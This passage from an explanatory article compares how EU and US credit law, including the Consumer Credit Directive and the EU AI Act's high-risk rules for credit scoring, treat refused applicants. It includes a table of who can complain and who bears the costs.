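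The directive is less clear about the low band because it gives no figure for "likely". A 70% chance of repaying is likely in the everyday sense, but a supervisor might think a 30% chance of default is far too high. The lender must also consider the applicant's own income and expenses, so two applicants with the same score could get different answers. Someone who would have repaid may resent a refusal that the law describes as in their interest, but they can at least ask for a person to explain and review an automated assessment.

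The directive also forbids discrimination on the grounds listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. These include social origin and property, which come closer to social deprivation than anything in the US Act. But a lender may offer different conditions if objective criteria, presumably including the chance of repayment, justify them. EU law on racial equality still restricts neutral policies that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can justify them. A US lender with the same policy now has much less to justify to federal regulators.

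The EU's AI Act adds rules for the scoring system itself. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when the purpose is to detect fraud. The firm that builds the system must check its data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. The lender must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using the system, and must explain its role to a refused applicant who asks. The Act sets no maximum gap in approval rates. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

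### Who can complain, and who pays?

| Law | Party it mainly protects | Who can complain | Who must justify | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US equal credit rules before July 2026 | Creditworthy applicants | Refused applicants, even without proof of intent | The lender, if a policy had unequal effects | The lender, for testing and changing its policies |
| US equal credit rules since July 2026 | Applicants whom a lender treats differently on purpose | Refused applicants who can show intent | The applicant has to make the case first | Applicants whom a neutral policy harms |
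| Community Reinvestment Act | Local communities | Residents, to a regulator | The bank, when regulators examine it | The bank, within the limits of safety |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Borrowers who might not repay | Applicants, who can ask for a human review | The lender, before it approves | The lender, and refused applicants who would have repaid |
| EU AI Act | People whom a system scores | Anyone affected, to a national authority | The firm that builds the system and the lender that uses it | Both firms, and their customers if prices rise |

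None of these laws gives the 420 people in the low band who would have repaid a right to a loan. In the United States, a lender may approve everyone in the band in both groups if it accepts a fall in its surplus from 750 units to 450 and has enough capital to stay safe. In the EU, it would first have to satisfy itself, and perhaps its supervisor, that each of these borrowers is likely to repay.
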